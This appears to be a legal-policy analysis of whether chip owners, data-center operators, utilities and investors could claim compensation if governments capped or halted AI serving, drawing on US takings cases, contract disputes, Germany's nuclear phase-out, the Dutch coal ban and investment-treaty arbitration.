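Utilities would probably have a good claim to recover their costs under a serving limit, because commissions would have approved the plants and the utilities would not have caused the fall in demand. Louisiana courts ask whether a utility's decision was reasonable given what it knew or should have known at the time. But as Miller notes, that test also applies to the decision to continue a project. Entergy could therefore have trouble recovering money it spent on unfinished plants after a limit became likely.

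A utility that withholds information can also lose its claim to recover costs. South Carolina's commission found that a utility had hidden problems with a nuclear project it later abandoned, and Miller says the company could not recover $1.96 billion as a result.

The 1990s also showed how hard it is to judge whether a power plant has lost its value permanently. PP&L, which then owned most of the Susquehanna plant, won the right in 1998 to collect about $3 billion in stranded costs from its Pennsylvania customers. Talen now owns the plant and expects to earn up to $1.4 billion a year from supplying Amazon. The customers who paid for the earlier loss seem to have no claim on that income. A commission that made ratepayers pay for idle gas plants could avoid this outcome by giving them a share of the proceeds if demand returned.

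## Would United States law require the government to pay?

A utility that loses its data-center customers can ask a state commission to let it recover its costs. A company with idle chips has no such option and would have to sue the federal government, normally in the Court of Federal Claims. It would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation".

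The government can usually regulate property without paying the owner, although it must pay for property it takes. A regulatory taking is a rule so burdensome that the government must pay as if it had taken the property.

No American court appears to have ruled on a limit on AI serving, and recent legal writing on AI and takings mainly covers trade secrets and local bans on data centers. The best evidence comes from cases where the government idled other kinds of property, including gold mines, oil barges and a nuclear plant.

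### The three tests

When the government seizes or occupies property, it nearly always has to pay, even if the loss is tiny. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court applied this rule to cable-television equipment on the roof of a New York apartment building, for which the state had set compensation to the landlord at $1.

A rule that only restricts how owners use their property is harder to challenge. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned building on them. In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that destroys all economic use of land is a taking, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

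It is unclear whether the *Lucas* total-loss rule covers chips. In the same opinion, the Court wrote that owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should expect that new rules might make it worthless. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes a case in which two judges struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to reveal their formulas, but disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applied to trade secrets or only to land. Chips would rarely qualify anyway, because idle accelerators keep an estimated 5–20% of their value even under the harsher limit considered earlier. Buildings and grid connections keep more.

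Most claims would therefore depend on a balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York City block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges weigh three factors: how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The last factor is the vaguest, but judges are more sympathetic to an owner when the rule resembles a seizure than when it spreads a burden across a whole industry.

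Owners seldom win under this test. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders who had lawfully acquired eagle feathers lost their case after the government banned them from selling the feathers. They could still own the feathers, give them away or charge people to look at them.

### Capping chips or taking them

The Agriculture Department once required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking and that personal property has the same protection against seizure as land. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a limit on production might cost growers just as much without being a physical taking.

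That distinction could change what the government owes by billions of dollars. Suppose the government wants to stop AI serving on 40% of the computing equipment at the two-year-old, one-gigawatt campus described earlier. That 40% has a book value of $6.7 billion. If the government takes the equipment, it owes the owner the market value, perhaps about $6.7 billion, though it could then use or resell the chips. If the government lets the owner keep the equipment but forbids serving, it may owe nothing.

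If the United States used eminent domain to bring chips into monitored sites, as Scher and colleagues suggest it might, the government and the owners could disagree about the price. In an earlier example, a chip was worth $20,000 before a serving limit and $6,000 after it. When courts value property, they usually ignore changes in price that the government's own project has caused, so the owner would ask for $20,000. The government would reply that the limit was a separate and lawful rule, and offer $6,000. The government would have a better case if the limit came years before the purchase than if one law imposed the limit and authorized the purchase. Compensation normally doesn't cover lost business profits.

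The government could require owners to move their chips without seizing them. If an owner keeps title, chooses the new site, uses the chips remotely and still earns the income, a court might treat the requirement as ordinary regulation, like a rule that companies must store explosives in approved warehouses. If an agency holds the chips and decides when they run, the owner's position is closer to that of the raisin growers in Horne v. Department of Agriculture, where the Supreme Court found a taking that required compensation.

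Inspections alone would probably not require payment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California could not make farms admit union organizers without compensating the farms, but it said that most health and safety inspections would not require compensation.

However, inspectors might learn trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed. Musser expects more detailed disclosure rules to face stronger legal claims, since a secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. If foreign inspectors leaked the internal settings of a developer's best model, the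 loss might exceed the value of the chips that ran it.

### The gold mines of 1942

The most useful precedent for a serving limit is probably a wartime order that closed most American gold mines. Copper mines were short of workers and machinery in 1942, so the War Production Board gave gold mines 60 days to stop operating. It exempted small mines and lifted the order in June 1945. Six mining companies sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims, and the government estimated it could owe $30–60 million.

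Justice Burton, writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), reversed the decision. He reasoned that the government had not occupied the mines, used them or made the owners sell their equipment. It had temporarily restricted a business for a proper purpose, and the owners' losses were incidental. The Court had earlier made the government pay for losses at a coal mine while it controlled the mine during the war to prevent a strike. Justice Harlan dissented in *Central Eureka*, arguing that closing the gold mines to free their workers was in substance a taking.

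A serving limit would be milder than the gold-mine shutdown in one way, because owners could keep operating up to the limit. But owners could argue that their chips would lose value while idle. The gold was still in the ground when the shutdown ended in 1945, whereas a shutdown of the same length, about two years and eight months, would use up more than half of a chip's five-year life.

The same argument would help owners distinguish their case from *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Land can recover its value when a pause ends, but accelerators age so quickly that a four-year shutdown is close to permanent. No court seems to have decided how to treat temporary limits on such equipment, so a long compulsory shutdown is one of the more uncertain cases.

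Three other gold companies lost even in the Court of Claims, because they could not show that they would have had enough supplies to keep operating if the order had not been issued. Similarly, a data-center owner would have to prove that the limit idled its chips. If demand had already fallen, or the site was still waiting for power, the owner would have little to claim.

### Oil barges and the size of the loss

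After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress required tank vessels in American waters to have double hulls and set dates for retiring those that didn't. According to Judge Hodges, the shipping company Maritrans had bought a fleet of barges in 1987 for about $240 million, raising part of the money by mortgaging the fleet. The law cut the working lives of the company's single-hull barges from 60 years to between five and 25.

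In *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (Schall, 2003), the court rejected the company's claim for the eight barges it had already sold, rebuilt or lost. Maritrans had sold five of them for nearly their original cost. It had rebuilt two for about $14 million each and could keep using them. By the company's own numbers, the law had reduced the value of its property by 13.1%, which was too little to require compensation. The court compared that loss with the value of the barges, not with the shareholders' equity. A company that had borrowed 80% of its fleet's value would lose about two-thirds of its equity from a 13.1% decline, but this would not help its claim.

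A serving limit could cause a much larger loss, but the size of the loss depends on what a court counts as the property. The next table uses the example of the two-year-old campus with 40% of its capacity idle.

| Property the court considers | Loss if training and resale are still allowed | Loss if training is also limited and transfers barred |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campus | 18–30% | 29–36% |
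| Only the idle 40% | 45–74% | 73–90% |

In 2011, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, wrote that it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when property lost less than half its value. By that standard, the owner would almost certainly lose if the court considered the whole campus, but might have a chance if it considered only the idle part. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court refused to consider the air above the terminal separately from the building. But chips are easier to separate, and Schall analyzed eight particular barges, not everything Maritrans owned.

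A special-purpose vehicle could have a stronger claim than a hyperscaler with the same number of idle chips. If the vehicle owns nothing but chips and a regulator idles all of them, its loss is near the high end of the table, whereas the hyperscaler also owns many chips that are still running. A judge would probably be suspicious of a company that created such a vehicle just before the limit took effect.

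Free permits would weaken claims further. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court noted that the owners could transfer some of their unused building rights to nearby sites, which reduced their burden. A company might have no net loss if scarcity raised the earnings of its remaining chips. If the government auctioned the permits, owners could show a larger loss.

Maritrans also argued that its barges would lose all their value after their retirement dates. Schall replied that a court must consider the whole period of ownership, including the years when the barges earned money. On that reasoning, a chip that had been used for three years of a five-year life could hardly qualify as a total loss, but one delivered the week before a shutdown might.

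The character of the government's action also counted against Maritrans, because the law covered the whole industry and every single-hull barge could leak. Schall contrasted this with *Yancey* (1990), in which the government had to pay farmers who sold healthy birds for slaughter because of a quarantine against avian influenza. Those birds had not posed the danger that the quarantine was meant to stop.

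Chip owners would try to compare themselves to the farmers. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, describe current AI applications as safe. If a limit idled chips that served only those applications, their owners could say they were losing money because of a danger that others had created. The government would answer that the same chips could run a dangerous model the next day.

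### What if the government encouraged the investment?

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers, and the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The AI Now Institute, which opposes a government bailout of the industry, cites both documents. Owners would also cite them to argue that the government had asked them to build.

A similar argument failed in the 1980s. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971 to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977, President Carter deferred such reprocessing indefinitely because other countries could use the technology to make nuclear weapons. Regulators stopped considering the company's application for an operating license, and Allied-General asked the government for $500 million.

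In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, Judge Yannello accepted that officials had encouraged companies to enter the business. The government still won, partly because Allied-General had invested under a law that already let regulators refuse a license on grounds of safety or national defense. Yannello compared the company to diet-food makers that lose money when researchers find that their artificial sweetener causes cancer. The claim was also premature, since regulators had never formally refused the license.

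According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), the Federal Circuit agreed there was no taking, for two main reasons. Nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and Allied-General built the plant knowing it might never receive a license. The court dismissed the official encouragement as "jawboning" because nobody had promised the company a license.

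Allied-General needed a license from the start, and regulators had warned that it was building at its own risk. AI companies are in a better position in one respect, because no general federal law requires a license to serve an AI model. A company that built a data center in 2025 could therefore reasonably expect to be allowed to use it. That expectation would be weaker for a data center begun after governments announced talks on a limit.

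It is hard to say how much notice is enough. The Coast Guard proposed double hulls in 1980, seven years before Maritrans bought its fleet, but withdrew the proposal in 1982. The courts still accepted that Maritrans had reasonably expected to use its barges for their full lives, so a few published proposals for AI treaties would probably not count as notice. Maritrans lost anyway because the other two factors were against it.

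The government could also quote the industry on the danger. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The many remarks of this kind would make it harder for an executive to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen strict rules. Still, most AI serving is routine work such as writing code, whereas plutonium has an obvious use in weapons. A judge might accept the danger argument for the most capable models and reject it for the rest.

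### Destroying chips

Owners would have a much better case for compensation if the government ordered them to destroy chips than if it capped AI serving, as a long dispute over bump stocks suggests. A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas, the Justice Department ruled in 2018 that they were illegal machine guns, and owners had to destroy or surrender them.

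Bump stock owners at first lost in *McCutchen v. United States*, where Taranto and Wallach (2021) both ruled for the government, but for different reasons. Taranto, writing for the majority, reasoned that a 1986 law already banned most machine guns, so nobody who bought a bump stock after that had a full right to keep it. Wallach, concurring, relied instead on the police power, the government's general authority to protect the public (Fed Circuit Blog, *Opinions Orders October 1 2021*, 2021).

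In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns, which removed the basis for the majority's reasoning. A group of owners revived an earlier case, and in May 2025 the Court of Federal Claims let their claim of a physical taking go ahead (*The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, 2025, Midpage).

In June 2026, the Court of Federal Claims again rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy or surrender property doesn't appropriate it (Inverse Condemnation, *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking*, 2026). The claim covers 85,000 bump stocks. The court also let the manufacturer Slide Fire seek payment for its patents, reasoning that the bump-stock rule was meant to permanently end all use of them. These rulings only allow the case to continue, and the owners could still lose.

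Taranto's reasoning would not help the government much with chips bought under current law, because no existing law makes an ordinary accelerator illegal to own. But if Congress passed a law in 2027 that allowed regulators to order the destruction of unregistered chips, the reasoning could help with chips bought after that, because buyers would own them subject to the law.

Wallach's reasoning is a greater threat to owners. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied payment for oil facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from Japan. A court might treat chips the same way if a rogue system were about to use them. The argument would be less convincing for chips in a monitored data center,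 because inspectors could switch them off.

### Four measures compared

The next table applies these cases to four ways of enforcing a limit. The ratings are judgments, and different facts could change any of them.

| Measure | Likely test | Owner's claim | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on serving above a limit | *Penn Central* | Weak | Separate ownership of the idle chips, or a rule aimed at one company |
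| Compulsory shutdown | *Penn Central*, possibly *Lucas* | Weak if short, uncertain if it lasts as long as the chips | New chips with no other use |
| Removal to monitored sites, owner keeps title and remote use | *Penn Central*, possibly physical taking | Uncertain | Government control over when the chips run |
| Removal to monitored sites, government takes title or possession | Physical taking | Strong | Little more needed |
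| Destruction or surrender | Physical taking | Fairly strong | No emergency and no earlier law against owning the chips |

The form of the rule also affects when owners can sue. Maritrans could sue over its remaining barges before their retirement dates, because Congress had fixed the dates and left no discretion. Allied-General sued too early because regulators had not made a final decision. If a serving law lets owners apply for exemptions, they will probably have to apply and be refused before a court hears their claims.

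### Lenders and suppliers

Many of the companies that would lose money from a limit don't own any of the chips it would idle. NL Industries had built an expensive fleet to carry used nuclear fuel to Allied-General's plant, and the fleet became useless when the plant couldn't open. Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, held that losing a customer in this way is not a taking. Nvidia would face the same obstacle to compensation if its customers stopped buying accelerators. So would a landlord whose tenant had left, or a power company that had expected to supply a data center.

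Secured lenders would do better if the government took the accelerators than if it only capped their use. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a bankrupt builder's suppliers had liens (claims on property as security for a debt) on unfinished Navy boats. The government took the boats, which made the liens worthless, and the Supreme Court ordered it to pay. A lender with a lien on an accelerator could similarly claim part of any payment. If a cap only made the accelerator less valuable, the lender would have to show a regulatory taking and would probably fail.

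### Lawsuits over data-center moratoria

Several American localities have temporarily banned new data centers, and developers have begun to sue. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) reports that Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium in 2026 and that a developer sought $100 million from the county, partly on takings grounds. The county repealed the ban after two weeks. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the developer then dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. As a result, no court ruled on the takings claim.

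The suit also argued that Texas counties have no power to impose a moratorium. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) calls their authority a central question in Texas. That question would matter less for a national limit, since Congress has broad power over interstate commerce.

In North Carolina, a developer has sued Chatham County after spending more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center. The developer claims vested rights, a state-law doctrine that can protect a project if its owner spent money in reliance on a valid permit. Vested rights are often easier to prove than a taking. But Congress could override a state's vested-rights rule, so owners suing over a federal limit would still have to rely on the Fifth Amendment.

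The law firm Vorys thinks takings claims are stronger when a government keeps extending a moratorium, applies it selectively or uses it as a disguised ban. A treaty that began as a one-year pause and continued for six years could count as repeated extension. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in Congress to halt the construction and upgrading of large data centers nationwide, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

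### Broken promises may be easier to prove

A company with a government contract may be able to sue for breach of contract instead of bringing a takings claim. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favorable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but the government had to pay for breaking its promise.

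The contrast is even clearer in nuclear fuel, where Allied-General had encouragement but no promise, and lost. Electric utilities had contracts requiring the Energy Department to start collecting their used fuel by January 31, 1998. The department didn't, and according to the Court of Federal Claims, an appeals court found that it had breached its contracts with all the utilities. The government has since paid more than $10 billion in damages. In one of these cases, the Court of Federal Claims awarded nothing extra for a taking, so a contract may replace a takings claim instead of adding to it.

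The government's promise has to cover the risk of new rules. Congress once charged utilities a fee to clean up uranium plants, and the utilities objected that it broke their old fixed-price contracts. They lost on appeal because the fee was a general tax to deal with a problem for society, not a retroactive price increase, as the Court of Federal Claims notes in an opinion republished by Hollingsworth LLP (2021). A serving limit would also be a general law, so an AI company would probably need a contract in which the government had agreed to bear the cost of such changes to win.

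Ordinary sales to federal agencies offer little protection, because most such contracts let the agency cancel at any time. An agency that cancels pays for work done and the costs of stopping, but not for the profits the company expected.

Companies that lease federal land could have a stronger claim to payment. Two oil companies paid $156 million for the right to explore off North Carolina, and Congress then passed a law that delayed their plans longer than the leases allowed. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered a full refund. A company that leased federal land for a data center might recover its rent, but not if its lease was subject to future laws. The government can still include such terms in new leases. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* argues that Congress has full authority to set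 conditions for data centers on federal land.

Public loans give borrowers a weaker basis for claiming compensation. In November 2025, the Energy Department agreed to lend Constellation $1 billion to restart the Crane nuclear plant, whose power Microsoft will buy. A loan agreement commits the government to lend money, but normally doesn't guarantee that the borrower's customers will be allowed to keep using electricity. If a limit made it harder for a borrower to repay, the government would share the loss as a lender, whether or not it owed compensation.

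### Does a treaty change the answer?

The Fifth Amendment still applies when the government acts under a treaty, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement does not free the government from the Constitution's limits. If American officials seized chips to carry out a treaty, the government would owe the same payment as if Congress had ordered the seizure on its own.

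But a treaty might make a regulatory taking harder to prove. Yannello accepted that the government had given up commercial reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" to win an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and still found no taking. With an AI treaty, the government could similarly argue that American companies had to accept a loss because China would not otherwise limit its own chips. The treaty would also spread the burden across the industry in many countries, making the limit look less like a seizure from a few owners.

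Owners could point to *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Iran, the government had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the deal but left open whether the government owed compensation for ending those suits, so it evidently did not think that making a deal with a foreign country ruled out compensation.

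The government might also cite a federal statute that bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing claims that depend on a treaty. Owners would answer that their right to payment comes from the Constitution. That answer should usually succeed if American officials enforced the limit under an American law. It would not help an owner whose claim rested only on a promise of compensation in the treaty.

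## Could investors claim compensation in Europe or under investment treaties?

The Fifth Amendment does not bind foreign governments. A company with idle chips in Frankfurt or Dubai would need to rely on local property law or an investment treaty. In these treaties, countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let them sue before an international tribunal. Europe has some of the most useful court cases because Germany and the Netherlands have both shortened the operating lives of expensive power plants and then fought the owners over compensation.

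### Taking property and controlling its use

The main European rule is Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. It protects people and companies of any nationality, in the UK as well as the EU. A state may take property only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, but it may pass laws to control how owners use it. Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the same protection when the EU acts or a member state carries out EU law.

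In a case about a coal plant, the appeal court in The Hague explained that a state that takes property normally has to pay for it (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). When a state only controls how the owner uses the property, the lack of payment is one factor in deciding whether the state has struck a fair balance between the public and the owner. Judges also consider how badly the rule hurts the owner, whether the owner could have foreseen it when investing, and how much notice the state gave.

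Owners therefore try to show that a rule has in effect taken their property. This is hard under Dutch law because judges look at the whole business. An owner that keeps some economic interest in it, or a meaningful use for its assets, has not lost its property. Idle chips and grid connections would keep some of their value, so courts would probably treat a serving limit as a control on the use of property rather than a taking.

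### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate but set no closing dates. Companies could transfer allowances to newer plants. In late 2010 a new government wanted to keep nuclear power for longer, so parliament enlarged the allowances enough to extend the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extra allowances and fixed a closing date for every plant.

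The owners sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany had not expropriated the plants, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). Under the German constitution, expropriation requires the state, or someone the state favors, to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired anything. By the same test, a serving limit would not be expropriation, but transferring chips to the government would be.

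The court also held that parliament could cancel the 2010 allowances without paying for the lost output. The companies had done nothing to earn these allowances, which came from a political decision, and had held them too briefly to reorganize their businesses around a 12-year extension. Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants, but the judges accepted that parliament could respond to a change in public attitudes towards a high-risk technology. A government that limited AI after an accident abroad could use the same argument.

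However, a rule that only limits the use of property must still be proportionate under German law, and sometimes it is proportionate only if the state pays. The court found two losses of this kind. The first was that RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall could no longer use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates. Those allowances deserved more protection because they were compensation for the original phase-out, and RWE had received some of them in return for dropping a lawsuit. The second was money that companies had spent on their plants in the few months when the extension was official policy.

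Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains that it never took effect. It needed a binding decision from the European Commission, which had sent only an informal opinion. The law would also have made the companies try to sell their allowances before getting compensation, without knowing what terms they had to accept.

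The dispute ended in 2021 with a settlement of about €2.428 billion, according to the German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. The German environment ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU* ("Main results of the talks with the energy companies") gives the breakdown.

| Loss | Paid by the government |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall's unusable 2002 allowances | €1,425 million |
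| RWE's unusable 2002 allowances | €860 million |
| Investments devalued by the reversal (EnBW €80 million, E.ON €42.5 million, RWE €20 million) | €142.5 million |
| Output lost when parliament cancelled the 12-year extension | 0 |

RWE received €33.22 per megawatt-hour for 25.9 million megawatt-hours, and Vattenfall received the same price for 35.3 million. Vattenfall sold another 13 million to E.ON at €13.92 each, and the government paid the difference. Compensation for devalued investments covers only money that companies spent between October 28, 2010 and March 16, 2011, according to the draft contract from Germany's environment ministry.

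Vattenfall had also brought a treaty claim against Germany in 2012. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in a United Nations database of investment disputes, records that the company asked for €4.7 billion and settled for €1.425 billion, about 30%, before the tribunal ruled on whether Germany was liable. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* argues that this shows the threat of arbitration can lead a state to pay. The threat may have helped, but €1.425 billion is the same sum the table gives for Vattenfall's 2002 allowances, and the Constitutional Court had already held that the government must make up for those. RWE, a German company that could not use a treaty against its own government, got the same price per megawatt-hour.

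Suppose Germany caps AI serving in 2028 and, to settle a lawsuit, gives a company permits to serve with 100 megawatts until 2033. If parliament cuts this to 60 megawatts in 2030, the company has a claim much like RWE's for losing the use of 40 megawatts for three years. If parliament instead raises the company's limit to 150 megawatts and reverses the increase five months later, the company can probably recover only what it spent on extra chips in those months. That would still be more than Allied-General got in the United States for relying on official encouragement.

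### The Dutch coal ban

A Dutch law of December 2019 banned power plants from burning coal and gave their owners notice instead of compensation. The most modern plants have until 2030, including one near Rotterdam that cost Uniper about €1.6 billion and started generating in 2014. RWE's older Amer plant had until 2025.

A court in The Hague rejected the companies' claims for compensation in November 2022. SOMO, which campaigns against corporate abuses, reports in *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* that the court found the owners could have foreseen a ban if their plants' emissions did not fall sharply before 2020. The court also took into account what they could still earn before the ban began, according to SOMO. A minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, confirms that the court accepted both the five-year and the ten-year transition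 periods.

Uniper appealed and lost in June 2025. It argued that its plant would be worthless after 2030, but the Hague Court of Appeal pointed out that the law banned only the use of coal. Uniper had praised the good locations and useful grid equipment of its coal sites in its sustainability report, and had announced plans to make hydrogen at this one. Even if the plant had to close, Uniper would still have a 79-year lease on valuable industrial land. A data-center owner could face the same difficulty, since it would probably still have a useful grid connection. A cloud company that has told its investors how easily its chips switch between training and serving would also struggle to argue in court that the chips have no other use.

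A ten-year transition is a quarter of the life of a coal plant that would otherwise run for 40 years. A quarter of a chip's six-year life is 18 months, so a government could give chip owners a comparable transition and still have the limit take effect before the 2030s. A limit that took effect immediately would be harder to defend. When the Netherlands made the Hemweg coal plant close with almost no transition, it paid the owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million.

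### Who can bring a treaty claim?

Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 international investment agreements in force. A typical one protects investors from one country who own assets in another, so Microsoft could not use a treaty to sue the United States over a data center in Virginia. Tribunals usually award money and rarely order a government to change its law.

Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi conclude in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026) that a foreign data center would count as a protected investment under most treaties. They are less sure about companies that reach customers only over the internet. Tribunals may see a company with no local office or equipment as a trader rather than an investor. If Malaysia capped the AI services that its residents could use, a developer serving them from Texas would probably have no claim, while the foreign owner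 of a data center in Johor might have one.

Shareholders and lenders can sometimes sue too, because many treaties protect shares, loans and bonds. A fund that owns part of a data center might have a claim even if the operating company is local. But Quinn Emanuel warns that coverage of debt varies a lot, and that a lender is not protected just because the borrower is.

Companies can also choose which treaty protects them by owning an investment through a subsidiary in the right country, if they do it early enough. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then sued under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. Once governments open serious talks on a serving limit, it may be too late for companies to restructure their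 ownership to gain treaty protection.

### What tribunals have decided

Investors who object to a new rule usually make two claims. One is indirect expropriation, in which a state removes nearly all of an investment's value, or the investor's control over it, without seizing it. The other is a breach of fair and equitable treatment, which covers arbitrary or discriminatory conduct and broken promises that an investor reasonably relied on. Almost 95% of investment treaties include this phrase, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. States often answer that they were using their police power to protect the public.

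That defense worked in *Methanex v. United States* (2005). California had banned MTBE, a gasoline additive that was polluting drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the ingredients, claimed about $970 million. The tribunal held that a rule made for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to make it. Methanex lost and had to pay about $4 million in costs. The tribunal also required a legally significant connection between the ban and the company. Methanex had trouble showing one because it only supplied an ingredient, and a chipmaker might have the same trouble if a serving limit led its customers to stop buying.

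Philip Morris lost a similar case against Uruguay in 2016. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette pack and allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal found no expropriation, because the company still had a valuable business and the rules were a proper use of the police power. One of the three arbitrators dissented over the single-version rule because he thought too little evidence supported it. Governments that limited AI serving can expect the same objection, since experts disagree more about the dangers of AI than about those of smoking. Neither this award nor the Methanex award was annulled.

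Claims of indirect expropriation would mostly fail because an owner with 40% of a campus idle would still have a business, as Philip Morris did.

Claims of unfair treatment have succeeded more often, especially against Spain. In 2007 Spain guaranteed high prices to renewable power plants for as long as they operated, and later replaced the guarantee with a lower return set by a regulator. Investors brought more than 50 cases and have won most of those decided so far. In *Antin v. Spain*, a tribunal awarded €101 million in 2018. A committee refused to annul the award in 2021, and England's Court of Appeal upheld it in 2024. Quinn Emanuel finds that investors who could point to a specific promise did better than those who relied on general legislation. A Gulf state that signed a 20-year power and operating agreement with a cloud company would be at more risk from such claims than one that only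 advertised itself as an AI hub.

*Windstream v. Canada* (2016) is probably the best warning for a government planning a temporary limit. Ontario had signed a long-term contract to buy power from an offshore wind farm, then paused all offshore wind development because of scientific uncertainty. The tribunal found that Ontario did relatively little to resolve the uncertainty and left the company in limbo, and it awarded the company C$25.2 million. If a treaty ordered owners to power off their chips until monitoring technology matured, governments would have a stronger defense against similar claims by visibly paying for the research.

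Investors also tend to recover less for plans than for money already spent. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), a tribunal held that Peru had indirectly expropriated a planned silver mine by revoking its permission after local protests. The company claimed more than $500 million, based largely on the mine's expected profits, but the tribunal awarded it about $18 million for what it had invested. Investors in many planned data centers would be in the same position.

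No published arbitration award seems to deal with a restriction on AI. The closest disputes concern security. Huawei is suing Sweden under a treaty with China for excluding its equipment from 5G networks, and the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia has threatened the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim over an emergency order. Some treaties have security exceptions, and a few let the state decide when they apply. Where a treaty has no exception, lawyers still disagree over whether a state must compensate investors for national security restrictions, according to Freshfields' *International arbitration trends in 2026*.

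A state that loses a case may also fail to pay. According to a study by the World Bank's arbitration center, cited by Quinn Emanuel, states have paid or settled about 90% of the damages awards whose outcome is known. But Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to 15 in one year. In 2025 the European Commission decided that paying the Antin award would be illegal state aid, so investors have looked for Spanish assets outside the EU.

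### Which data-center hosts have treaties?

American companies own most of the world's AI computing, but the United States has relatively few investment treaties. The table shows where US investors could take a host country to arbitration and gives examples of other investors who could.

| Host | Can US investors bring a treaty claim? | Others who can |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No | British and German investors |
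| Saudi Arabia | No | German and French |
| Bahrain and Oman | Yes | British |
| Malaysia | No | British and Dutch |
| Singapore and South Korea | Yes | British |
| India | No | Emirati |
| United Kingdom | No | Emirati and Singaporean |
| Germany, France and the Netherlands | No | Chinese |
| Ireland | No | Almost none |
| Poland, Romania and seven other EU members | Yes | Chinese, though some older treaties are narrow |
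| China | No | German and Dutch |

Several of the largest American projects abroad are in countries marked "No". Quinn Emanuel lists Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the Emirates, Google's $15 billion AI hub in India and a 500-megawatt site that xAI plans in Saudi Arabia. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the Saudi site would cost about $20 billion, bringing the total for the three projects to roughly $50 billion. A treaty could still cover the owners if they hold the sites through a subsidiary in a country such as Britain or Germany, but companies seldom publish such details. Without a treaty, the owners would depend on local courts and on any promises the host government made in its contracts.

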